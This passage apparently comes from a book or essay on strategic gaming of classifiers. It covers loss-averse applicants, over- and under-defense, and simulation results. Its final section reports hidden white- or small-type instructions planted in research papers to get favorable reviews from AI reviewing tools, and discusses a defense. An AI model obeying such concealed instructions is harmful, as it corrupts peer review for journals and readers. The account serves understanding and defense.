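If applicants are loss-averse, the school's requirement of 70 books is too strict. A book costs 0.1 but feels to them like 0.225, so nobody buys more than eight. The 11 qualified applicants who own 51 to 61 books would need more than eight to reach 70, so they buy none, and the school rejects them. A threshold of 59 would sort everyone correctly. The higher threshold guards against gaming that doesn't happen, which Lv and colleagues call *over-defense*.

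The opposite mistake is *under-defense*, which occurs when people game more than a rational person would. They may do this because people tend to overrate small chances. Under a standard formula for this bias, a 5% chance of success can count for as much as 13%. Some applicants will then spend money on a long shot that a rational person would ignore, and the threshold may be too low to keep out those who succeed.

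Lv and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier on six datasets. A classifier designed for rational people was 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate when the simulated people were biased. In that case, a classifier designed for biased people was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the one designed for rational people. When everyone was rational, the two kinds had similar accuracy.

The size of that advantage is weak evidence about real applicants, because the simulated people had the kinds of bias that the second classifier was designed to handle. The experiment shows that a wrong assumption about behavior can make a classifier perform much worse. To find out which assumption is right for a particular group, someone has to observe that group, as the researchers in Kenya did.

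### Writing for an AI reader

When software reads text, a writer can try to influence the software without changing what a human reader sees. In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions to AI systems. The instructions were in white or extremely small type and typically asked for a favorable review. They were probably aimed at peer reviewers who let an AI system read the paper for them.

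This case is easier to interpret than the mortgages or the diagnoses. A hidden request for praise doesn't improve the research, so a higher rating would be pure gaming. The intention is less clear, since one author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The count doesn't establish how common the practice was, because the search would have missed papers with better-hidden instructions. It also doesn't establish whether any of the instructions worked.

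Adding a hidden sentence takes an author almost no effort, whether the research is good or bad, so a journal can't counter this by raising its standards, as the school did with books. But the journal can remove the opportunity by giving the software only the text that a human reader would see. Authors could still adapt the visible text to whatever the software rates highly, which is much harder to tell apart from writing well.
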